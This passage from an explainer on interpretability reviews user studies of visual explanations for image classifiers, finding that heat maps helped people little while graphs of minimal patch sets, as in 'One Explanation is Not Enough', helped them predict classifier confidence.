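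People have also had trouble using other visual explanations. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018) asked crowd workers to predict a model's answers and failures. Getting to know the model as a black box helped them, but the explanations didn't. In *HIVE* (2021), participants used visual explanations to choose the correct prediction from four options, and generally struggled. Automatic measures of explanation quality correlated poorly with how well people did, so measurements such as the pixel counts above can't show whether an explanation is useful.

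The most encouraging result, from *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), concerns minimal explanations. Shitole, Li and colleagues divided each image into 49 patches and searched for small sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. They tested each set by blacking out or blurring the rest of the image, so their method, unlike the formal one, doesn't cover every possible change. For 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough. They then showed people a graph of up to three sets per image, which also gave the classifier's confidence after further patches were removed.

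Sixty engineering students took part, with 20 expected in each of three groups. For each of ten images, they saw two versions with different parts covered and chose the one they thought the classifier would more confidently assign to the original class. With the graph, they got 8.6 out of 10 right on average. With two kinds of heat map, they got 5.4 and 5.3, hardly better than guessing. The students who used the graph took longer to answer, but they were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, unlike the students who used the heat maps.

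Another 40 students used reduced versions of the graph. Those who saw only the minimal sets, without the effects of removing patches, scored significantly lower than those with the full graph. A formal explanation like the one for the binary numbers also gives people only a minimal set. It might be more useful if it showed how the answer could change once one of the facts in the set is no longer fixed, but nobody seems to have tested this with logical explanations.
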